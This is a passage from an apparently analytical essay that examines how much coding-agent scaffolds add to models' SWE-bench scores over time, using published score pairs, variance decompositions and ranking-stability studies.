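The effect of SWE-Doctor's method is harder to separate from that of its larger budget. On Verified, it cost $0.43 per issue against $0.23 for mini-SWE-agent, which could have made almost two attempts for the same money. Without a comparison at equal cost, it is unclear whether SWE-Doctor's 2.0-point gain came from better tests or a larger budget. On Pro, it cost $0.64 against $0.52. The difference would not pay for a second attempt, so the diagnosis probably explains most of the larger gain there.

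METR gave a model the same token budget in every scaffold and plotted its score at each level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures, to see whether more tokens would still help. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), which selects and merges patches from different leaderboard entries, compares its selector with a random pick and with the best single entry. The second comparison shows whether the selector improves on using the best entry alone.

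The SWE-bench leaderboard does not control for the number of attempts. In the bash-only setting, each model runs in one plain loop, while an entry on the full leaderboard may have made several attempts per task. Part of any gap between them therefore comes from extra attempts, and a model in a plain loop could close some of it without new tools by running several times and using a selector to choose one result.

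## How large was the gap, and when did it shrink?

Measuring how the value of scaffolds has changed over time requires two series of scores, one of which always uses the same simple scaffold. A leaderboard that mixes single runs with repeated attempts doesn't provide this. The UK AI Security Institute published two such series in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

### The Institute's two lines

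The Institute's chart plots the average success rate on SWE-bench against model release dates from 2023 to 2025. The red line shows the strongest model at each date in a simple ReAct agent. The blue line shows the strongest agent, meaning the strongest model with the best external scaffold of its date. Both lines rise in steps because each shows the best score so far.

In the chart, the best scaffolded agents stayed ahead of base models run in a plain loop. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolds gave what the UK AI Security Institute calls an "almost 40% increase in average success rate" over the best base model. According to the chart's caption, even the newest and strongest base models had historically failed to match the best agent of the previous generation.

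The Institute's most recent tests, which cover models released up to October 2025, show signs that the gap is narrowing. The Institute does not say when the gap narrowed or by how much, and it does not choose among the possible causes. It also does not name the models and agents on the chart, because it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers.

It is unclear whether the peak of "almost 40%" is in percentage points or is a relative gain. The chart's axis runs from 0 to 100%, which suggests percentage points. But relative gains are also usually stated as an increase "over" something, and the Institute uses percentages that way elsewhere in the same report. When it writes that models beat biology experts by up to 60%, it means 60% more than the experts' score of 38%.

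The version of the benchmark is also unclear, because the Institute writes only "SWE-bench" and cites the original 2023 paper, without mentioning Verified. The wording doesn't settle either question, but scores other groups published for late 2024 narrow the possibilities.

### Frontier gap and same-model gap

The Institute's chart shows the distance between two records, and different models may hold them. This is the frontier gap. Let $R(m,s)$ be the resolved rate of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, and let $s_0$ be the minimal scaffold. If $M_t$ and $S_t$ are the models and scaffolds that people have tried by date $t$, the frontier gap is

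$$F(t)=\max_{m\in M_t,\;s\in S_t}R(m,s)\;-\;\max_{m\in M_t}R(m,s_0).$$

The same-model gap compares two scaffolds, $s$ and $s'$, with the model held fixed:

$$G(m;s,s')=R(m,s)-R(m,s').$$

Write $G_t(m)$ for the largest such gap so far, from the minimal scaffold to the best one that anyone has tried with model $m$. Let $a$ be the model inside the best agent and $b$ the best base model. Then

$$G_t(b)\;\le\;F(t)\;\le\;G_t(a).$$

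The right-hand inequality holds because $b$ scores at least as high as $a$ in the minimal scaffold, so the frontier gap subtracts at least as much as $a$'s own gap does. The left-hand inequality holds because the best agent scores at least as high as the best agent built on $b$. If the same model has both the best agent score and the best minimal-scaffold score, all three quantities are equal. Otherwise the frontier gap can change even if scaffolds add as much to each model as before.

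Some invented scores show how. Model P comes out first and model Q a year later.

| Situation | P, minimal | P, best scaffold | Q, minimal | Q, best scaffold | Frontier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Q's release | 30% | 60% | | | 30 points |
| Q is new, and nobody has tried it in another scaffold | 30% | 60% | 50% | | 10 points |
| Later, a team fits a scaffold to Q | 30% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
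| Alternatively, Q gains little, but a team improves P's scaffold | 30% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 30 points |

When Q appears, the frontier gap falls from 30 points to 10, although the scaffold still adds 30 points to P. The frontier gap returns to 30 when Q gets a scaffold that suits it. In the last row the frontier gap is 30 points, as it was at the start, but the newest model gains only 5 points from a scaffold.

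The gap on the Institute's chart could therefore narrow even if scaffolds help as much as ever. The gap between scaffolds running the same model is a better measure of a scaffold's effect, but no one has published it as a regular series.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024

The largest well-documented same-model gap on SWE-bench Verified dates from the Institute's peak. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in one simple scaffold to get comparable scores for predicting how well agents would do by 2026.

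This scaffold gives the model a bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor that can undo changes. It allows 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. When the history outgrows the context window, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages except the instructions. The prompt tells the model to find the faulty files, fix the bug, write a test that demonstrates it, run the tests and submit.

With this scaffold, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.1% of the tasks. The best public leaderboard entry that Pimpale and colleagues knew to be using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the makers of the coding tool Aide, had resolved 62.2%, a gain of 29.1 points, or 88% in relative terms. Starace later cited this as a gap of roughly 30 points for a single model on a single benchmark, so the evidence is narrow.

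Pimpale and colleagues call the first score "low elicitation" and the second "high elicitation". Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. They say the best scaffolds give a model more tools or computation, and often have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. So the 29.1 points probably come partly from repeated attempts, as well as from better tools.

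The lower score may also understate what a plain loop can do. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in "SWE-agent + tools", a loop built around bash with an editing tool. The best scaffold scored only 13.2 points higher than that, so more than half of the 29.1-point gap is between two fairly simple scaffolds. The 50-message limit may explain part of this, since a run that reaches it must stop even if the work is unfinished.

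The gap was smaller for the June 2024 version of the model, which resolved 26.9% of tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold and, according to Guo and colleagues, 33.6% with SWE-agent. This 6.7-point gap is close to the 7.0 points that SWE-agent's interface had added for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite.

These figures also allow a rough check on the Institute's "almost 40%". The best base model in Pimpale and colleagues' data was OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, which scored 34.2%. Unless another agent had already beaten 62.2%, the frontier gap at the end of 2024 was about 28 points, or 82% in relative terms, and neither figure is near 40. If the best agent on the Institute's chart also scored 62.2%, a gap of 40 points would put the best base model at about 22%, not far above the 20.6% that GPT-4o scored in the simple scaffold. A relative gain of 40% would put it at about 44%, between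 the two simple-scaffold scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The relative reading fits these numbers slightly better, but the fit depends on a loop whose details the Institute has not published. It also assumes that the chart uses Verified. The original 2,294 tasks are harder. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of them in SWE-agent, but 17.1% of Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simpler scaffold. The peak was large on either reading, but reporting it as "40 points" would go beyond what the Institute wrote.

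### Same-model gaps from 2024 to 2025

For later models, the evidence consists of scattered pairs of scores. Some come from Epoch AI, the research organisation for which Brand and Denain wrote their analysis of Verified. Epoch AI reported in a newsletter post on why benchmark scores are hard to compare that switching the scaffold changes scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

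Epoch AI does not give the scores behind the differences, so they could be percentage points or relative gains. An earlier example suggests they are points. Brand and Denain wrote that a good scaffold can raise performance "by up to 20%" and supported this with score pairs 7.9, 10.2 and 24.6 points apart. The relative gains for the same pairs are 13%, 44% and 75%, which fit "up to 20%" much worse.

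The table gives the model's release date, and the gap in percentage points between the lowest and highest score in each source.

| Model | Released | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 33.1% (simple loop) | 62.2% (best public entry) | 29.1 | Pimpale and colleagues |
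| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (native scaffold) | 10.9 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 62.3% (not specified) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 33% (SWE-agent's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (native scaffold) | 7.8 | Guo and colleagues |
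| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | not given | not given | up to 11 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | not given | not given | up to 15 | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 74.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.2% (native scaffold) | 2.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (native scaffold) | 4.1 | Guo and colleagues |

Few of these pairs come from a single laboratory that ran both scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues measured the lower score themselves and took the higher one from the public leaderboard. Brand and Denain tested DeepSeek's model with their own tools and compared the result with the score DeepSeek reported. Guo and colleagues took their figures from leaderboards, project pages and developers' announcements.

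Among Anthropic's models, the gap fell with each generation, from 29.1 points to 10.9, 7.8 and 4.1. But the same-model gap did not fall for every model. DeepSeek R1-0528, released in the same month as Claude Sonnet 4, had a gap three times as large. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in the same month as Claude Opus 4.5, had a gap of up to 15 points. The Epoch AI post concludes that scaffolds have a huge effect on agent benchmarks, "especially on weaker models". If that is right, the gap would fall first for the strongest models, which are the only ones the Institute's chart follows.

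Failed tool calls may also account for part of DeepSeek's 24.6-point gap. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools in their scaffold, and runs in which this happened counted as failures. Agentless avoids the problem because the model calls no tools. A plain loop that accepted commands as ordinary text might have suited DeepSeek better and narrowed the gap without any planning or checking.

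The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may describe the same run. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested the model on 489 of the 500 tasks. If the 63.7% score covers only those tasks, counting the other 11 as failures gives 62.3% on all 500. If the 70.2% score also covers only the 489 tasks, the gap in Brand and Denain's row shrinks from 7.9 points to 6.5.

The table omits xAI's Grok 4 because measuring the gap requires scores from two scaffolds, and Grok 4 has only one usable score. That score is 58.6% in SWE-agent, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, an independent August 2025 comparison of 13 models.

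### What separates the scores besides the scaffold

Measuring the scaffold's effect requires holding everything else constant, and these same-model pairs rarely do. They often differ in reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses to think before it answers. The 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent comes from a run with extended thinking, and the same source gives 74.4% at medium effort. That 2.4-point difference is more than half of the 4.1-point gap in the table. For this reason, Guo and colleagues warn against treating developers' own scores as controlled comparisons with open-source scaffolds.

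Results reported under the same scaffold name may come from different settings. Vals AI ran models in SWE-agent with a limit of 150 steps and measured 65.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. Guo and colleagues list 72.4% for the same model in "SWE-agent + tools". For GPT-4o, Vals AI has the higher score, 27.2% compared with 23.2% in Guo and colleagues. These differences are as large as many of the gaps attributed to different scaffolds in the table. Agentless with GPT-4o also has two scores, 38.8% in Guo and colleagues' table and 33.2% in Brand and Denain's note, but these may be for different versions.

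A change of scaffold can also affect two models unequally, which a single gap figure doesn't show. In August 2025 SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 was on par with Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues give their scores there as 65.0% and 64.9%. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 led by 3.8 points. Taken at face value, these results suggest that SWE-agent's special commands helped GPT-5 a little but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.

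The programming interface used to call the model also affects scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on Verified from using its newer interface instead of the standard one. The number of tasks varies too. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, Epoch AI uses 484 and the official leaderboard uses 500. A score of 75% on 477 tasks would be 71.6% on 500 if the model failed all the missing ones. The actual difference is probably far smaller, since Epoch AI found that at least one run had solved 11 of the 16 tasks it leaves out.

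Chance sets a lower limit on what the table can detect. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, a score of 75% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{500}}\approx 0.019,$$

or about 1.9 points. The error of a difference is somewhat smaller than for two independent samples, because both scaffolds face the same tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro's 2.0 points still amount to only ten tasks. That gap could easily be noise. The 29.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not.

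The choice of scores to compare also biases the gaps. The higher score in each pair is usually the best one published, and the best score tends to rise as more teams try to beat it. Guo and colleagues list six scaffold results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two for Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model had more chances to show a large gap. The newer model's gap may be smaller simply because fewer people worked on it.

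The lower scores depend on how carefully the simple loop was built. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its test environments and its scaffold, which is still a plain loop, and changed its token limits. Scores rose significantly, according to its page on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers of SWE-bench avoid tuning mini-SWE-agent to raise scores. This makes their results more comparable between models, but a carefully tuned loop might score higher and leave a smaller gap.

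The table shows that gaps of 15 to 30 points existed in 2024. By late 2025, the leading models' gaps had fallen to a few points, though some models still had gaps above 10 points. The table doesn't show how much a particular scaffold feature is worth, and it can't be used to rank models by how much they depend on scaffolds.

### Dating the decline

The next table uses the same sources to roughly reconstruct the frontier gap on Verified. Each row compares the highest reported score in a minimal scaffold with the highest reported score of any agent at about that date.

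| Date | Best minimal scaffold | Best agent | Frontier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 34.2% (o1) | 62.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 28.0 points |
| February 2025 | 52.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 70.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 17.4 points |
| August 2025 | 67.6% (Claude Opus 4) | 74.9% | 7.3 points |
| November 2025 | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.1 points |

The 74.9% figure comes from OpenAI's February 2026 statement on SWE-bench Verified, which gives it as the best score six months earlier and 80.9% as the best at the time of the statement. The other figures come from Pimpale and colleagues, Brand and Denain, and Guo and colleagues. Unlike the Institute's chart, this table includes native scaffolds among the agents. With only external scaffolds, the last gap would be even smaller, because OpenHands reached 77.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 points above mini-SWE-agent.

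By this measure, the gap shrank by three quarters between the end of 2024 and August 2025. The first drop, from 28.0 to 17.4 points, is the least certain because the minimal scaffold also changed. The first row uses Pimpale and colleagues' loop, which was limited to 50 messages, while the later rows use mini-SWE-agent, which did not exist until July 2025. Some of the drop may come from a better minimal scaffold.

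The "SWE-agent + tools" scaffold can be used to check this trend because Guo and colleagues' table includes it for three successive model generations. It resolved 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The best agents of the same dates scored 13.2, 7.0 and 1.7 points higher. The late-2024 gap is less than half as large as in the first reconstruction, but it narrows over the same period. The decline in 2025 therefore does not depend on the change of loop, although the size of the peak gap does.

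Two comparisons fit the Institute's remark that new base models had not matched the previous generation's best agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8%, well below the best agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (62.2%), and Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6%, a little below the best with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (70.2%). In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in the same minimal scaffold passed the record from three months earlier, though another agent may have raised that record in the meantime. The pattern may therefore have ended just after the period covered by the Institute's data.

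Few people expected scores with a simple scaffold to rise so quickly. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores, once for their simple scaffold (low elicitation) and once with the best public scores included (high elicitation). For January 2026 they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, a gap of 33 points.

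The best agent fell 6 points short of its forecast, while Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent beat the low-elicitation forecast by almost 23 points. The difference between the two loops may again explain part of that surplus, but probably not all of it, because the surplus is so large. The gap closed mostly because scores in plain loops rose faster than the trend and, to a lesser extent, because the best agents' progress slowed.

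Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the spread of long built-in reasoning, and warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster than forecast. The slowdown at the top may have different causes, including flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

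## How much of a score is due to the scaffold, and how much to the model?

A same-model gap shows how much a change of scaffold affected one model's score. To find out whether scores in general depend more on the scaffold or on the model, researchers have to run several models, each in several scaffolds, on the same tasks. Two teams did this for software-engineering tasks in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the model explained about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold did. Most of the disagreement comes from the models and scaffolds each team chose.

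### Splitting a grid of scores

Suppose an evaluator runs every model $m$ in every scaffold $s$ several times. The score of run $r$ can then be written as

$$y_{msr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_s+\gamma_{ms}+\varepsilon_{msr}.$$

$\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average over all scaffolds lies above or below $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_s$ is how far scaffold $s$'s average over all models does. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting $\mu$ and the two effects, so it is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. The last term is the variation from one run to the next. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses these definitions to analyse scaffolds on medical tasks.

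In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each pair of model and scaffold ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scaffolds were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. One of the models was DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained using R2E-Gym. Another was Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral.

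| Average resolved rate over ten runs | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Scaffold average | 47.5% | 34.7% | 41.1% |

The two model averages are 8.2 points above and below the overall average of 41.1%, and the two scaffold averages are 6.4 points above and below it. If model and scaffold did not interact, DeepSWE-preview would score 39.3% in nano-agent (41.1 − 8.2 + 6.4). It scored 31.4%, so the interaction is 7.9 points. Shares of the variance are proportional to the squares of the three effects (8.2, 6.4 and 7.9), which gives 39% for the model, 24% for the scaffold and 37% for the interaction. Chance explains little of this, because with ten runs each average is accurate to within about half a point.

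Devstral-2 led by 32.1 points in nano-agent and by 0.5 points in R2E-Gym, so we can't say how much better it is without naming the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues summarise a grid in a slightly different way. They take the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds and average it over the models, which gives the scaffold variance. The model variance is the reverse, the variance across models within one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. In terms of the three effects,

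$$\text{scaffold variance}=\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{MS}^2,\qquad \text{model variance}=\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MS}^2,$$

so the interaction $\sigma_{MS}^2$ counts in both.

### Three similar models in increasingly elaborate scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 100 Verified tasks, chosen to keep the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. Each model attempted the tasks twice in each of three scaffolds, with at most 50 steps per task.

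The minimal scaffold appends every step to the history, describes its tools at length, passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool call and accepts an empty patch. The improved scaffold cuts the context to 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving the relevant ones, simplifies the tools, explains errors and retries up to three times. The full scaffold adds a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions and contradictions, and the ability to roll back to an earlier state.

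| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The average variance in score is 18.48 squared percentage points across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.80. Both averages include 1.8 from the interaction between scaffold and model. Subtracting it leaves 16.7 for the scaffold and 0.6 for the model.

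The run logs suggest how the scaffolds helped. In the minimal scaffold, a model often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests while repairing the target. The improved scaffold kept the model more focused, and its patches were smaller. The checks in the full scaffold caught test commands that had tested nothing and edits that had failed. The minimal scaffold also used more tokens over the whole experiment (109 million) than the improved scaffold (70 million) or the full one (82 million).

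The order of the models changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds gives nine comparisons, and the two models swapped places in six of them. Six is the maximum, because a pair of models can swap places in at most two of the three scaffold comparisons. However, if the three models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each scaffold, there would still be six swaps in 17 of 36 cases, or 47% of the time.

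### Is there any model difference to measure?

That raises the question of whether the grid detected any difference between the models. Each score in the table rests on 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a score near 58% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{200}}\approx0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, which is a noise variance of about 12 squared points. Three equally good models would then differ from one another with an expected variance of $\tfrac{2}{3}\times12\approx8$ squared points (the factor $\tfrac{2}{3}$ arises because the variance is taken around the average of only three scores). The observed model variance was 2.37 on average and 4.22 at most, well below what noise alone would produce.

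This estimate is crude because every model faced the same 100 tasks, so chance differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. A second estimate uses only the variation between reruns. Bjarnason and colleagues found that reruns of one setup on the 500 Verified tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That corresponds to 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points for the average of two runs. The scores of three equally good models would then have a variance of about 3.7, still more than the 2.37 observed.

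But the two runs of each pair in the grid never differed by more than one point, although a standard deviation of 3.4 would lead one to expect gaps of almost five. If reruns in this experiment really were that steady, the small differences between the models are real on these 100 tasks, but they would still be weak evidence about other tasks. If two models disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the gap between them would move by about five points from one sample of 100 tasks to the next. The largest gap between models in any of the three scaffolds was also five points.

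The evidence for a scaffold effect is much stronger. All three models improved at both steps, and the average rose from 53.2% in the minimal scaffold to 63.2% in the full one. With 600 attempts behind each average, that 10-point rise is about 3.5 standard errors, so the experiment shows that these scaffolds differ. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative. Its denominator is close to noise, so a slightly different sample of tasks could have made the ratio 4 or 40.

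### Three working scaffolds

Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best systems now resolve about 99% of tasks. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, that add structured tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each pair made one attempt at each of the 642 tasks, with 50 minutes per task and no limit on steps. Only mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds.

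| Resolved, of 642 tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The choice of scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these two models, only one was statistically significant (Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, $p=0.03$), and six tests will produce one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Inkling, by contrast, solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a split far too lopsided to be due to chance.

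Dan and colleagues then split the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed). The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65.0%, which includes variation such as a run failing by chance.

A share of 0.29% sounds like nothing at all, but it is a share of something very large, the variance of a single yes-or-no result. With an overall success rate of 93.9%, that variance is $0.939\times0.061\approx0.057$. The scaffold's share of it, expressed as a standard deviation, is

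$$\sqrt{0.0029\times0.057}\approx0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. In the same way, the model's share comes to 3.9 points and the interaction's to 1.4. Converting the scaffold effect in the Verified grid the other way gives about 0.7% of the variance in outcomes, so even there, where the scaffold dwarfed the model, it would have looked negligible as a share.

The scaffolds differed more in how many tokens they used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while its success rates in the two differed by only 1.6 points. But GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so a scaffold that saves tokens with one model may save none with another. How the agents used their time also depended mainly on the model. GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its working time testing, building and checking code, whereas Inkling spent 42–51% of it reading and searching.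 The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold, so much of the money went to long attempts that failed.

### Why the two grids disagree

With both experiments in the same units, the contrast is plain.

| | 100 Verified tasks | 642 Pro V2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.1% | 93.9% |
| Spread between scaffolds | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
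| Spread between models | 0.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Interaction | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Scaffold variance divided by model variance | 7.80 | 0.22 |

The first reason is the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues' claim concerns only models of similar ability, so they picked three with nearly the same score on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice almost guarantees a small model variance. They also acknowledge that the leaderboard they used to show that the models were comparable itself mixes models with scaffolds. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which is weaker than their other two models and produces nearly all the model variance in their grid. Without Inkling the ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.81, but both variances are then below half a squared point and hardly worth comparing.

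The two grids also used different kinds of scaffold. The minimal scaffold in the Verified grid was deliberately poor, whereas all three scaffolds in the other grid were products that programmers use. Leaving out the minimal scaffold cuts the difference between the best and worst scaffold averages from 10.0 points to 5.2. Even the full scaffold in the Verified grid was not strong by ordinary standards. Kimi K2.6 scored 60.5% in it, but 73.87% on the whole of Verified in the compression study described earlier, where it simply kept its full history. Limits of 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply may have held it back in the grid.

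The height of the scores also matters, because a scaffold has little room to help a model that already solves 96% of the tasks. Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, correct for this. A gain of 0.41 in log-odds lifts a model from 53% to 63%, but lifts another from 96% to only 97.3%. Measured this way, the best and worst scaffolds are 0.41 apart in both the Verified and Pro V2 grids. The exact match is luck, since GLM-5.3 doesn't share in the Pro V2 gap and Kimi K3's part of it rests on a net difference of 11 tasks. Even so, the two teams seem to have found scaffold effects of broadly similar strength. The grids differ in the spread between their models, which is 0.08 in log-odds for Verified and 1.45 for Pro V2.

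So neither ratio describes scaffolds in general. The scaffold will nearly always look decisive in a grid of closely matched models, and minor in a grid that mixes strong and weak ones.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a larger experiment that doesn't depend on the choice of ratio. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on Verified tasks, repeated runs with nothing changed, and counted the tasks whose result flipped between two runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of results that flipped was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold and 26% for a change of model.

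None of the three scaffolds led consistently. On a set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The gaps were much larger for some pairs of scaffold and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with the small model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not let a model continue a reply that has hit the length limit, but it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that the best scaffold on 45 SWE-bench tasks depended on the model.

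This pattern of small average effects and occasional large interactions agrees with the Pro V2 grid, where only one pairing, Inkling in Pi, stood out. Costs showed a similar pattern. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs per attempt were within 10% of each other.

Liu and Han also calculated that, with 445 tasks and one run per scaffold, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, the chance of detecting even a 13-point difference was only about 50%. The average over several models is therefore more reliable than a comparison on any one model, which could easily have missed a real scaffold effect of two or three points.

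### Predicting a pair from its parts

If interactions are mostly small, it should be possible to predict how a model will do in a scaffold that nobody has yet tried it in. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested this with item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Such a model gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Ge and colleagues split the ability in two, so the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$ is

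$$P=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j),$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the task, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. There is no interaction term. A scaffold adds the same amount of log-odds to every model, which means fewer points for a model near the ceiling.

They fitted the formula to public leaderboard results, leaving out some pairs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On Verified, the formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions based only on each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a version given access to the answers.

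This is good evidence that adding abilities works as an approximation, but weaker evidence that interactions don't matter. Most of the formula's score comes from knowing which tasks are hard, as the 0.852 shows, and an interaction of a point or two, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models, would hardly affect it. Ge and colleagues caution that the formula may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds. The formula cannot describe cases like DeepSWE-preview, which did slightly better in the scaffold it was trained with, where Devstral-2 lost almost half its score.

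### Which rankings hold up?

A leaderboard only needs to put its entries in the right order, but the evidence on whether that order holds when scaffolds change looks contradictory at first. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings stay stable across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that changes in scaffold often make model rankings unreliable.

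The two papers rank different things. Ndzomga asked whether a small selection of tasks could stand in for a whole benchmark, even for agents whose scaffold had played no part in choosing the tasks. The best selection methods ranked agents well, reaching a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full results and putting about 90% of all pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, explaining 65% of the variation between agents for an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 90% when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold. But Ndzomga's agents are fixed pairs of model and scaffold, so their stable order doesn't show that two models would keep their order if both moved to a new scaffold.

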